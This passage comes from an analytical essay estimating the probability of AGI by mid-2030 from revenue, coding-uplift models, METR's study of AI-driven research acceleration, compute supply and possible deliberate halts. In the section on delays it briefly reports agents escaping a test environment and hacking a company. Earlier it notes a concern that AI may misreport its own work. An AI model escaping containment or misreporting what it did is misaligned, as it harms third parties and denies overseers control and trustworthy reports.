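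A tool nowhere near AGI could justify the entire $10 trillion. Todd calls the figure an order-of-magnitude guess. He reasons that $100 trillion would be close to the output of the whole world, that $1 trillion seems too little, and that white-collar workers earn roughly $25 trillion. $10 trillion is 40 percent of that wage bill. An employer who pays $100 in wages could afford up to $40 for a tool that raises output by 40 percent, provided the extra output sells at the same price, so a tool that did this for every white-collar worker could justify the full amount.

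But AI companies are unlikely to keep the whole gain, because they compete with each other and with free models. If they kept a quarter of it, AI would have to raise white-collar output to 2.6 times its present level. By the bottleneck formula, AI would then have to take over at least 62 percent of all white-collar work, even if it did that work instantly. This is much closer to what Todd has in mind, but the remaining 38 percent could still be the long, context-heavy work that the sceptics expect AI to fail at.

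Spending can also grow faster than the work it pays for. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only 1.7. The extra spending may have bought better work that a count of pull requests doesn't capture, but revenue growth of this kind doesn't directly measure growth in ability.

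Slow adoption, by contrast, makes revenue understate what AI can do. Todd expects that a system earning $10 trillion for the first time would earn several times more once everyone had adopted it. AGI could therefore arrive while revenue was still far below $10 trillion, so disappointing revenue in 2029 would not rule it out.

The small rise in releases should hardly change an estimate that already counts the test results, because human bottlenecks would hold releases back whether or not AGI was close. The jump on the Remote Labor Index and the accelerating revenue are perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely if AGI will arrive by mid-2030 as if it won't. That would raise an estimate of 26 to 32 percent after the test results to between 31 and 41 percent. A higher ratio would be hard to defend, because both trends would look much the same if AI were mastering only self-contained projects.

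## AI that speeds up AI research

Most high estimates of AGI by 2030 assume that AI will learn to do AI research before it can do everything else. If AI still handled long, messy projects badly in 2028, that would hardly matter as long as it could soon do the research needed to fix the weakness. AI is strongest in coding, cybersecurity and mathematics, which 80,000 Hours notes have much in common with AI research. In its guide, 80,000 Hours suggests that a feedback loop could produce three to five years of algorithmic progress in less than one year. On existing trends alone, it expects a digital worker that can do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s, slightly too late for Demski's original forecast. Making four years of progress in one year could move that date to before the deadline.

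OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to start a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If they succeed, the weaknesses of present systems are less of a reason to doubt AGI by 2030. Patel observes, for example, that models don't learn on the job, but this is a reason for doubt only to the extent that automated researchers would also fail to solve the problem. The forecast then depends on when AI can take over AI research and on how much progress follows.

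### A simple model of coding uplift

*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. If they finish in one week what would take them two weeks without AI, the uplift is 2x. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a simple model that uses coding uplift to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would value above its human software engineers.

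The model works with uplift minus 1, so that AI that gives no help counts as zero, and assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. For a present uplift *u* and a doubling time *D*, the wait is

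*D* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1))

The table shows how the date changes with the inputs, counting from August 2026.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
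| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 20x | 66 months | Early 2032 |

Raising the finishing line from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The starting point and the pace matter much more, and the evidence for both is poor.

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from METR's follow-up trial with programmers, as roughly a lower bound for the starting point. METR thinks the trial understated the benefit. At the high end, an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher.

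The five-month doubling time relies more on Anthropic's surveys. The estimated uplift was 1.25x for a model released in September 2025 and 4x about seven months later. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the usual trend. Correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Greenblatt and Eli Lifland thought growth was slower.

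Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Kokotajlo replies that a constant bias doesn't affect the doubling time. If people always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles as often as the true one. But the two surveys are not very comparable. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's programming agent, and the second is a geometric mean. METR (2026) concluded in May that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

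A commenter on the August update raised a more basic problem. AI could multiply programmers' output many times over and still produce nothing without them, in which case no company would dismiss them. Under the bottleneck formula from the previous section, a 20x uplift requires AI to take over at least 95 percent of the work. If people must still do 10 percent, uplift can never exceed 10x, however fast the AI becomes. Extrapolating the exponential curve past 10x to 20x therefore assumes that AI will learn nearly all of the remaining human tasks.

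### The full model and its anchors

The AI Futures Project's full model simulates the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Human engineers and AI agents supply coding labour, which helps researchers find better algorithms. Better algorithms and more computing power raise effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the coding. The model also includes *research taste*, the ability to choose worthwhile ideas and experiments.

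Nobody knows how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, so the group estimates it in three ways and combines the results:

- Uplift, the anchor to which the group gives the most weight, uses today's coding uplift and its doubling time to infer when AI will cover the full range of coding tasks.
- Time horizon uses METR's measurements and a guess at the task length an Automated Coder could handle. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his guess from three years to one, at an 80 percent success rate.
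- Revenue uses the leading AI company's annualised sales and a guess at how much it would be earning when the Automated Coder arrives.

The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about tenfold a year at the pace of improvement the group measured in August. The group expects revenue growth to slow, so it assumes five- to sevenfold a year. The rate depends heavily on which company leads. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Revenue also rises when a company devotes more of its computers to serving customers, even if its AI gets no better.

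All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He found this striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than agreement between three independent estimates would, because the same people chose the inputs for each anchor and all three share the same assumptions about how computing power and algorithms will grow. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

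The group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, had a more serious flaw. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of it, aimed mainly at its faster-than-exponential version. When each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the starting horizon has little effect on when the curve passes any given length. If the next doubling takes four months, an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours reaches a work-year in 25 months. A horizon a thousand times shorter, about 11 seconds, reaches it in 35. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve and very little on the data. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past measurements badly.

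Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected parts of the model, but still saw good conceptual reasons to expect the trend to bend upwards. By August 2026 the group said the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including the disagreement over how sharply the curve bends. These weaknesses were one reason it added the uplift and revenue anchors. The new model is less exposed to titotal's objection, because uplift has a reasonably clear endpoint and a plain exponential gives similar results.

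The old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly higher bar than an Automated Coder, in December 2028. Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August he thought the later date looked better, and he again set his own forecast later than the new model's, though by less. In November METR's report surprised him by pointing toward an earlier date. Unknown mistakes are a good reason to be less certain, but they can make a forecast too late as well as too early.

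### From automated coding to AGI

Brendan Halstead gives a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, lowered from the full model's 70 percent. This is the published figure closest to the one in question. It matches Demski's original estimate, and the dates are only six months apart. But it is easy to misuse, because Halstead was forecasting the automation of coding, on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The forecast therefore excludes the possibility of a pause, a new law or a company's decision to delay a training run.

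To turn his number into a probability of AGI by mid-2030, a forecaster has to estimate how often AGI would follow an Automated Coder by then. If AGI follows in half of the futures that have an Automated Coder by January 2030, its probability is 30 percent, which was Demski's final estimate. If it follows in three quarters of them, the probability is 45 percent. AGI would arrive by other routes in a few more futures, but the August forecast can't support 60 percent for AGI unless AGI is almost certain to follow an Automated Coder, and to do so almost immediately.

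One of Halstead's reasons for the cut was that AI might become very good at technical work but remain unreliable in its judgement or in reporting honestly what it has done. Engineers would then have to check everything, so better programming skill would no longer save much time, and the first step could be delayed. Some of his other considerations pointed towards an earlier date, because the model used investment figures from the previous December, which he now thought too low.

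In the full model, AI advances from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI by improving at research taste until it can also direct the research. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

The length of this second step is mostly a matter of judgement. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up the design and production of chips, so Halstead capped the step at two, five or ten years in many of his simulations. He also thought that real research involves delays that a mathematical model leaves out, so he required the step to take at least six months in a quarter of the simulations. In August the group explicitly added one such delay, the time developers need to train a new AI with a better algorithm before they benefit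 from it. This made the fastest scenarios less likely.

### What the loop needs in order to sustain itself

Suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no more computers. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher lets the company run twice as many of them. The extra researchers speed up the search for the next improvement, but that improvement is usually harder to find. The loop sustains itself only if the speedup at least offsets the added difficulty.

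Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Efficiency is then proportional to effort to the power *r*, and new effort accumulates in proportion to efficiency. Solving these two relations shows that each doubling of efficiency takes

2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 2, each takes about 29 percent less time than the last, so a first doubling of six months leads to a runaway in under two years. If *r* is one half, each takes twice as long as the last, and the same loop needs 6, 12 and then 24 months.

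Research also requires experiments, which run on the same limited stock of computers. Twice as many AI researchers sharing the same machines will do less than twice as much research. If they do only 1.4 times as much, *r* has to be at least 2 for the loop to keep its pace. Also, if people still have to do a tenth of the research, AI can't make the whole process more than ten times faster.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR has little confidence in that conclusion. METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

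AGI by mid-2030 doesn't require runaway acceleration, however. If AI keeps progress at a constant 1.7 times the old pace, the remaining three and a half years will contain about six years of progress at the old pace. Anything that would otherwise have arrived by the start of 2033 would then arrive by mid-2030. A feedback loop that soon weakens could therefore still determine the forecast, provided it improves the abilities AI still needs for AGI and not merely the ones that are easy to train.

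### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic has published more about its own acceleration than other developers have, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how it is measured. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The studies of software firms and GitHub projects in the previous section support that warning.

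Self-reported productivity gains are higher still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model in October said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the simple model, 12x is less than one doubling from 20x, so Anthropic would have its Automated Coder in about four months. METR called these answers very weak evidence, since they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

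Anthropic also said in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a mistake that the models share could affect the whole series. OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the direction and had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

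These figures describe the amount of work done, which could grow without the models improving any faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the pace of progress directly. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that benchmark scores, combined using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

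Lorica notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. Anthropic's previous estimate, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and the difference comes from newer models that outsiders can't test.

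Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and says that AI is speeding up research by an amount hard to state exactly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also raises the concern that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. But METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted evidence, and did so prominently.

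In a public report in August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as large but still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less definite. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether the factor had reached two matters for Anthropic's safety policy, but the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 has little effect on a forecast of AGI.

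There is less evidence from other developers. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. It also reports that OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as having a "High" capability for AI self-improvement. Both are companies' descriptions of their own systems, and neither gives a rate.

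Naam reads the data from inside OpenAI as evidence against a fast feedback loop. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied, and the gap widened. He uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published anything as detailed. His finding and METR's can both be true, since AI may still need close direction on real research but help enough people with enough small tasks to speed up research overall. The Indian Express reports that most of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

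His criticism is stronger when applied to what the research produces. METR measured faster improvement on well-specified tasks and acknowledges that its index could exaggerate real improvement. Perhaps AI is accelerating progress mainly in skills that a computer can check. If so, the loop could produce AI that programs superbly long before it produces AI that can manage a client or run a year-long project.

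### What the November forecasts add

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's result implies an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x, since 80 percent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. That acceleration is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. If doubling research labour raised the pace of progress by only 1.4 times, a 1.7x acceleration would require almost three times as much labour.

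They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
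| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

A sixth method, a simple model by Tom Davidson, gives superintelligence in about a year if the software loop sustains itself. Because the model assumes this condition, it can't be evidence that the loop will sustain itself.

The earliest date in the table is also the least reliable, because it rests on the few simulations, under 4 percent even on Kokotajlo's inputs, that had produced such a large acceleration by November. Keeping only those simulations is reasonable if the model is sound and the world is on one of its fastest paths, but if the model is wrong, they may be wrong in the same way. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had not predicted the result but reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only simulations that also had an acceleration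 of just 1.2x in May, the forecast moved later.

How surprising the acceleration is depends on which estimate of it a forecaster accepts. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3x this year. If the overall acceleration is 1.4x, METR's figure when it includes other companies' models, and AI causes 80 percent of it, then AI contributes about 1.3x. That is at the top of Greenblatt's range, so it should surprise forecasters very little.

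Given the test results already counted, an acceleration of roughly the size METR reports seems 1.5 to 2 times as likely if AGI will arrive by mid-2030 as if it won't. The ratio would be higher if outsiders could inspect the evidence and if the improvement clearly extended to messy work. Multiplying the odds from the previous section's estimate of 31 to 41 percent by 1.5 to 2 gives a probability of 40 to 58 percent, before allowing separately for a deliberate slowdown or a shortage of computing power.

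## Computing power, money and deliberate delay before 2030

The range of 40 to 58 percent assumes that AI companies can keep buying computing power at roughly the present rate and that nobody makes them stop. Neither assumption is certain to hold until mid-2030.

The first assumption also explains the unusual shape of Demski's forecast. 80,000 Hours doubts that someone with no idea when AGI will arrive should give each of the next ten years about the same chance. Researchers are most likely to find more powerful AI while the computing power and staff devoted to it are growing fastest, and neither can keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. If AI can't contribute substantially to AI research by some point between 2028 and 2032, the chance that AGI arrives in any given later year, if it hasn't already, drops.

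### How fast computing power is growing

Published growth rates differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have used about five times as much computing power each year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an October 2026 finding that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold during a surge in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI says these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

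Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only while companies devote a rising share of their chips to them. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a company's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year. A share that starts at 10 percent reaches 80 percent after three years and can't double again. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that this kind of reallocation could continue for another one to two years.

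### What runs out first

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips. It used to devote most of its advanced capacity to phone chips, so AI chip production could grow much faster than total chip production by taking a larger share of that capacity. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI's share is already around half. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories.

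Epoch AI's figure is much lower, at about 12 percent of advanced logic (the part of a chip that calculates) for the four largest AI chip designers in 2025. The two sources may define "advanced" differently, but the gap changes the date when AI chips would take up all advanced production by only about a year. About 30 percent of yearly growth comes from more efficient chips, so production must nearly double for computing power to grow 2.5-fold. At that pace, a share of one half in late 2026 would reach 100 percent in late 2027, and a share of 12 percent in 2025 would reach it in late 2028. New factories would push both dates back somewhat, while phone makers who refused to give up their share would bring them forward.

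Memory and packaging have no such slack. The same four designers bought over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside an AI chip, and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* treats logic as a softer constraint because AI companies could outbid other buyers for it. Outbidding others for high-bandwidth memory would gain them little, because they already buy most of it.

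New factories need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Drawing on remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, Todd thinks ASML's maximum output might let world chip production grow by only 20 percent a year from 2029. With better chips adding 30 percent a year, computing power for AI would grow by roughly 50 percent a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56) instead of tripling. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five. Even the 30 percent gain from better chips may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that designers have made chips faster partly by using less precise numbers, moving from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and have little precision left to cut.

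Electricity probably won't become a hard limit until after 2030. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI will use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028 at current chip sales, and a tenfold increase would bring that to 40 percent. If computing power grows 2.5-fold and chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, as Epoch AI reports, consumption grows about 1.8-fold a year, so the tenfold increase takes four years, until 2032. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the present price, but planning rules and a shortage of skilled workers could still delay new power plants.

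Money is already tighter. A June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need loans, investors or faster-growing revenue to spend more. Companies are building data centres that could train a model in 2028 with 100 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, which Todd thinks they could afford only if AI revenue also reaches trillions.

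Larger projects also take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about six months, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Investors who want to see a return before paying for the next step therefore wait longer each time. OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing 2.2-fold a year in 2025. Had that rate continued, it would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

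That slowdown had not yet affected OpenAI in 2026. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing power that year, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI also forecasts that its data centres will grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Determined companies can also shorten the waits, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

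Growth in the number of researchers should last a little longer. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and two more tenfold increases would give it 300,000 by about 2033. Discoveries get harder to make, so steady progress needs a growing workforce. Todd expects that growth to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can do the work instead. If growth in both staff and computing power slows dramatically, he thinks two years of progress could take five to seven years.

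Growth in computing power therefore looks likely to slow around 2028 to 2030, but it is less certain that AI progress will slow to match. After 2023, growth in new chip capacity fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold, yet the length of tasks AI could complete doubled faster than before because reinforcement learning on checkable answers more than made up the difference. Another new method could do the same in 2029, although developers can't predict when they will find one.

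### Whether reasoning makes progress more expensive

Money could also run short because models now improve partly by reasoning more. A company pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for reasoning every time a model does a task. That reasoning can be very expensive. 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's statement that its models produced over 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, to solve one famous mathematical problem.

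Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's chart of task length leaves out what the work costs. He sees moderate evidence that the cost per hour of work is rising exponentially for the most capable agents. If so, a model might be able to complete a task in 2029 that takes a person a year, but cost more than an employee. Ord also argues that the same increase in computing power improves models much less through reinforcement learning than through pretraining.

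Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* answers both points. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so the burden may not last. Epoch AI has measured declines between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a $10,000 task would cost about $1,100 a year later. The data on reinforcement learning are also limited, and developers have probably made it much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

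Redwood Research found that the cost of AI relative to a person doing the same task had not risen from one leading model to the next, measured at each model's 50 percent time horizon. The horizon still doubled about every three months when spending on AI was capped at one thirty-second of the human cost. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains how the AI cost per task can rise while the relative cost does not. If a person costs $100 for a one-hour task and $1,000 for a ten-hour task, and AI costs $10 and $100, the AI cost rises tenfold but remains a tenth of the human cost.

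Ord's argument therefore lowers a forecast for 2030 only slightly. It would become important if AI began to get more expensive relative to a person, because companies could then run fewer AI workers on a limited supply of chips. Recent hardware makes that cost increase less likely. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold.

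### Why the outcome should turn on one more scale-up

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen could not see why Demski's probability was so concentrated on AGI needing only one or two more tenfold increases in computing power, and otherwise being decades away. He thought AGI might need a little more work on algorithms, a great deal, or anything in between, and that a forecaster should "smear" the probability across all these possibilities.

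Demski replied that the sudden drop comes from money and talent running out, while his uncertainty about how much computing power is needed is smooth. His second reason for lowering the hazard after 2030 was that the current approach to AI is less likely to work at all if the largest scale-up anyone can afford has produced nothing extraordinary by then.

A simple calculation supports Demski on the shape. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much more effective compute AGI requires, and spreads her probability evenly over the next 12 factors of ten. Effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, or slightly more than one factor of ten, so each year gets about 9 percent. If yearly growth in training compute then falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold, and progress in algorithms slows in proportion, effective compute grows by only about 0.3 factors of ten a year, and each year gets less than 3 percent.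 That is a fall by a factor of 3.4, even though she has spread out her probability as Benson-Tilsen recommends. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that repeating the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

But the calculation does not support a high total. The 9 percent depends entirely on choosing 12 factors of ten, and with 50 it would be about 2 percent. A forecaster who learns that growth will slow after 2030 should lower her probability for the 2030s, but she has no reason to raise it for the 2020s. If the slowdown starts in 2028, she should also lower her probabilities for 2029 and 2030.

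Demski used figures from Vladimir Nesov, who analyses AI computing power, in which the largest training systems grow about 3.55-fold a year, or 568-fold between July 2025 and July 2030. He conceded that if nothing else changed, he would put the chance of AI that does almost everything better than people at no more than 10 percent. At least 50 of his original 60 percentage points, and 20 of his final 30, therefore depended on better methods. Growth in computing power mainly explains when he expects AGI, and explains much less of his confidence that it will arrive. He noted that major changes in training had arrived about every two years, and thought one or two more might be enough if AI was by then speeding up the search for better methods.

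### A peaked hazard in numbers

The table shows two ways of reaching 60 percent by mid-2030. The peaked hazards are illustrative. The drop from 25 to 5 percent is a little larger than slower growth alone would imply because it also allows for Demski's doubt about the current approach.

| Twelve months to | Peaked hazard | AGI by then | Constant hazard | AGI by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 5% | 5% | 16.7% | 17% |
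| Mid-2027 | 12% | 16% | 16.7% | 31% |
| Mid-2028 | 25% | 37% | 16.7% | 42% |
| Mid-2029 | 25% | 53% | 16.7% | 52% |
| Mid-2030 | 15% | 60% | 16.7% | 60% |
| Mid-2031 | 6% | 62% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Mid-2035 | 5% a year | 69% | 16.7% a year | 84% |

With the peaked hazard, 44 of the 60 percentage points fall between mid-2027 and mid-2030. Both forecasters give the same probability of AGI by mid-2030, but they should update differently as time passes. Because AGI had not arrived by mid-2026, the constant forecaster should have dropped to 52 percent for the remaining four years, and the peaked forecaster only to 58 percent. If AGI has still not arrived by mid-2030, the constant forecaster still gives 60 percent for the following five years, while the peaked forecaster gives 23 percent. A peaked forecast is very hard to test early, and anyone who makes one should be ready to make a large revision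 in 2030.

The last year before the deadline also shows how much a chip shortage lowers the probability. If the hazard had stayed at 25 percent, the total would have reached 65 percent instead of 60. Reducing the range of 40 to 58 percent in the same proportion gives about 37 to 54 percent.

### From full speed to an unconditional forecast

Many of the shortest published timelines assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Removing that condition takes one multiplication:

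unconditional probability = full-speed probability × (1 − chance that a delay moves AGI past the deadline)

If the full-speed forecast is 60 percent and the chance of such a delay is 25 percent, the overall forecast is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45 percent. With a 10 percent chance of delay, it is 54 percent. A forecaster who accepts a 25 percent chance of delay and still wants an overall forecast of 60 percent needs a full-speed forecast of 80 percent.

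The 25 percent has to refer to futures in which a delay makes AGI miss a deadline it would otherwise have met. Most pauses are too short to do that. On the peaked schedule, a one-month industry-wide halt lowers the mid-2030 probability by about 0.6 percentage points. A one-year halt lowers it to 53 percent, and a two-year halt to 37 percent. Chip factories would presumably keep running during a halt, so developers would resume with more computing power and make up some of the lost time. If only one company pauses, its rivals can continue. If a company withholds a finished model from customers, its own researchers may still be able to use it.

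A longer halt is possible. Christiano, the former US government safety official, already thinks developers should probably slow down. 80,000 Hours describes how a swarm of AI agents broke out of its test environment and hacked a real company, Hugging Face. Another incident like that could increase support for a halt. Todd lists deliberate slowing by regulation as one of the two biggest reasons to expect slower progress. He doubts that even a huge crackdown would stop AI permanently, because the military and economic advantages are so large, but a delay of a few years would be enough to push AGI past 2030.

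Governments have ways to enforce a halt because so few companies can make advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, but partly loosened them later that year. As Epoch AI notes, several governments also impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. None of these measures was designed to stop AI development everywhere, and the loosening shows that a government can quickly reverse its policy.

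An American halt could delay AGI considerably even if China didn't join. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If China's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about two years to close that sevenfold gap. If computing power were the only difference between the countries, AGI that American developers would have built in 2029 would arrive in 2031, after the 2030 deadline, but AGI due in 2027 would still arrive in time.

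A war over Taiwan would cause a delay, but not a deliberate slowdown for safety. In February 2025, the chance of an invasion before 2030 was 25 percent on Metaculus. Todd expects an invasion to destroy most of TSMC's factories and interrupt the chip supply for perhaps a couple of years, although developers could keep using the chips they had. A forecast that assumes only "no deliberate slowdown" should already include this risk, so subtracting it separately would count it twice.

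A deliberate delay past mid-2030 would require a halt that begins within about three years, lasts a year or more and covers at least the American companies. A 10 to 25 percent chance of such a halt seems reasonable, though this is a judgement about politics that cannot be derived from trends in AI. Allowing for this chance reduces the range of 37 to 54 percent to 28 to 49 percent.

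## The objection that key ideas are still missing

The range of 28 to 49 percent depends on AI companies doing roughly the right work, so that more computing power and faster research bring AGI closer. Benson-Tilsen doubts that they are, and gives their current work less than a 4 percent chance of leading to AGI by 2030. He thinks doing the wrong research three times faster would change very little. If he is right, much of the evidence about task length and AI-assisted research measures progress towards something other than AGI.

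### The argument and its premises

Benson-Tilsen argues that the probability of AGI should be spread over a long period because general intelligence probably needs several ideas about algorithms, computers don't contain these ideas by default, and there is no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them. He compares the ideas to the knowledge needed to build a bridge, since a pile of steel doesn't become a bridge until somebody understands loads.

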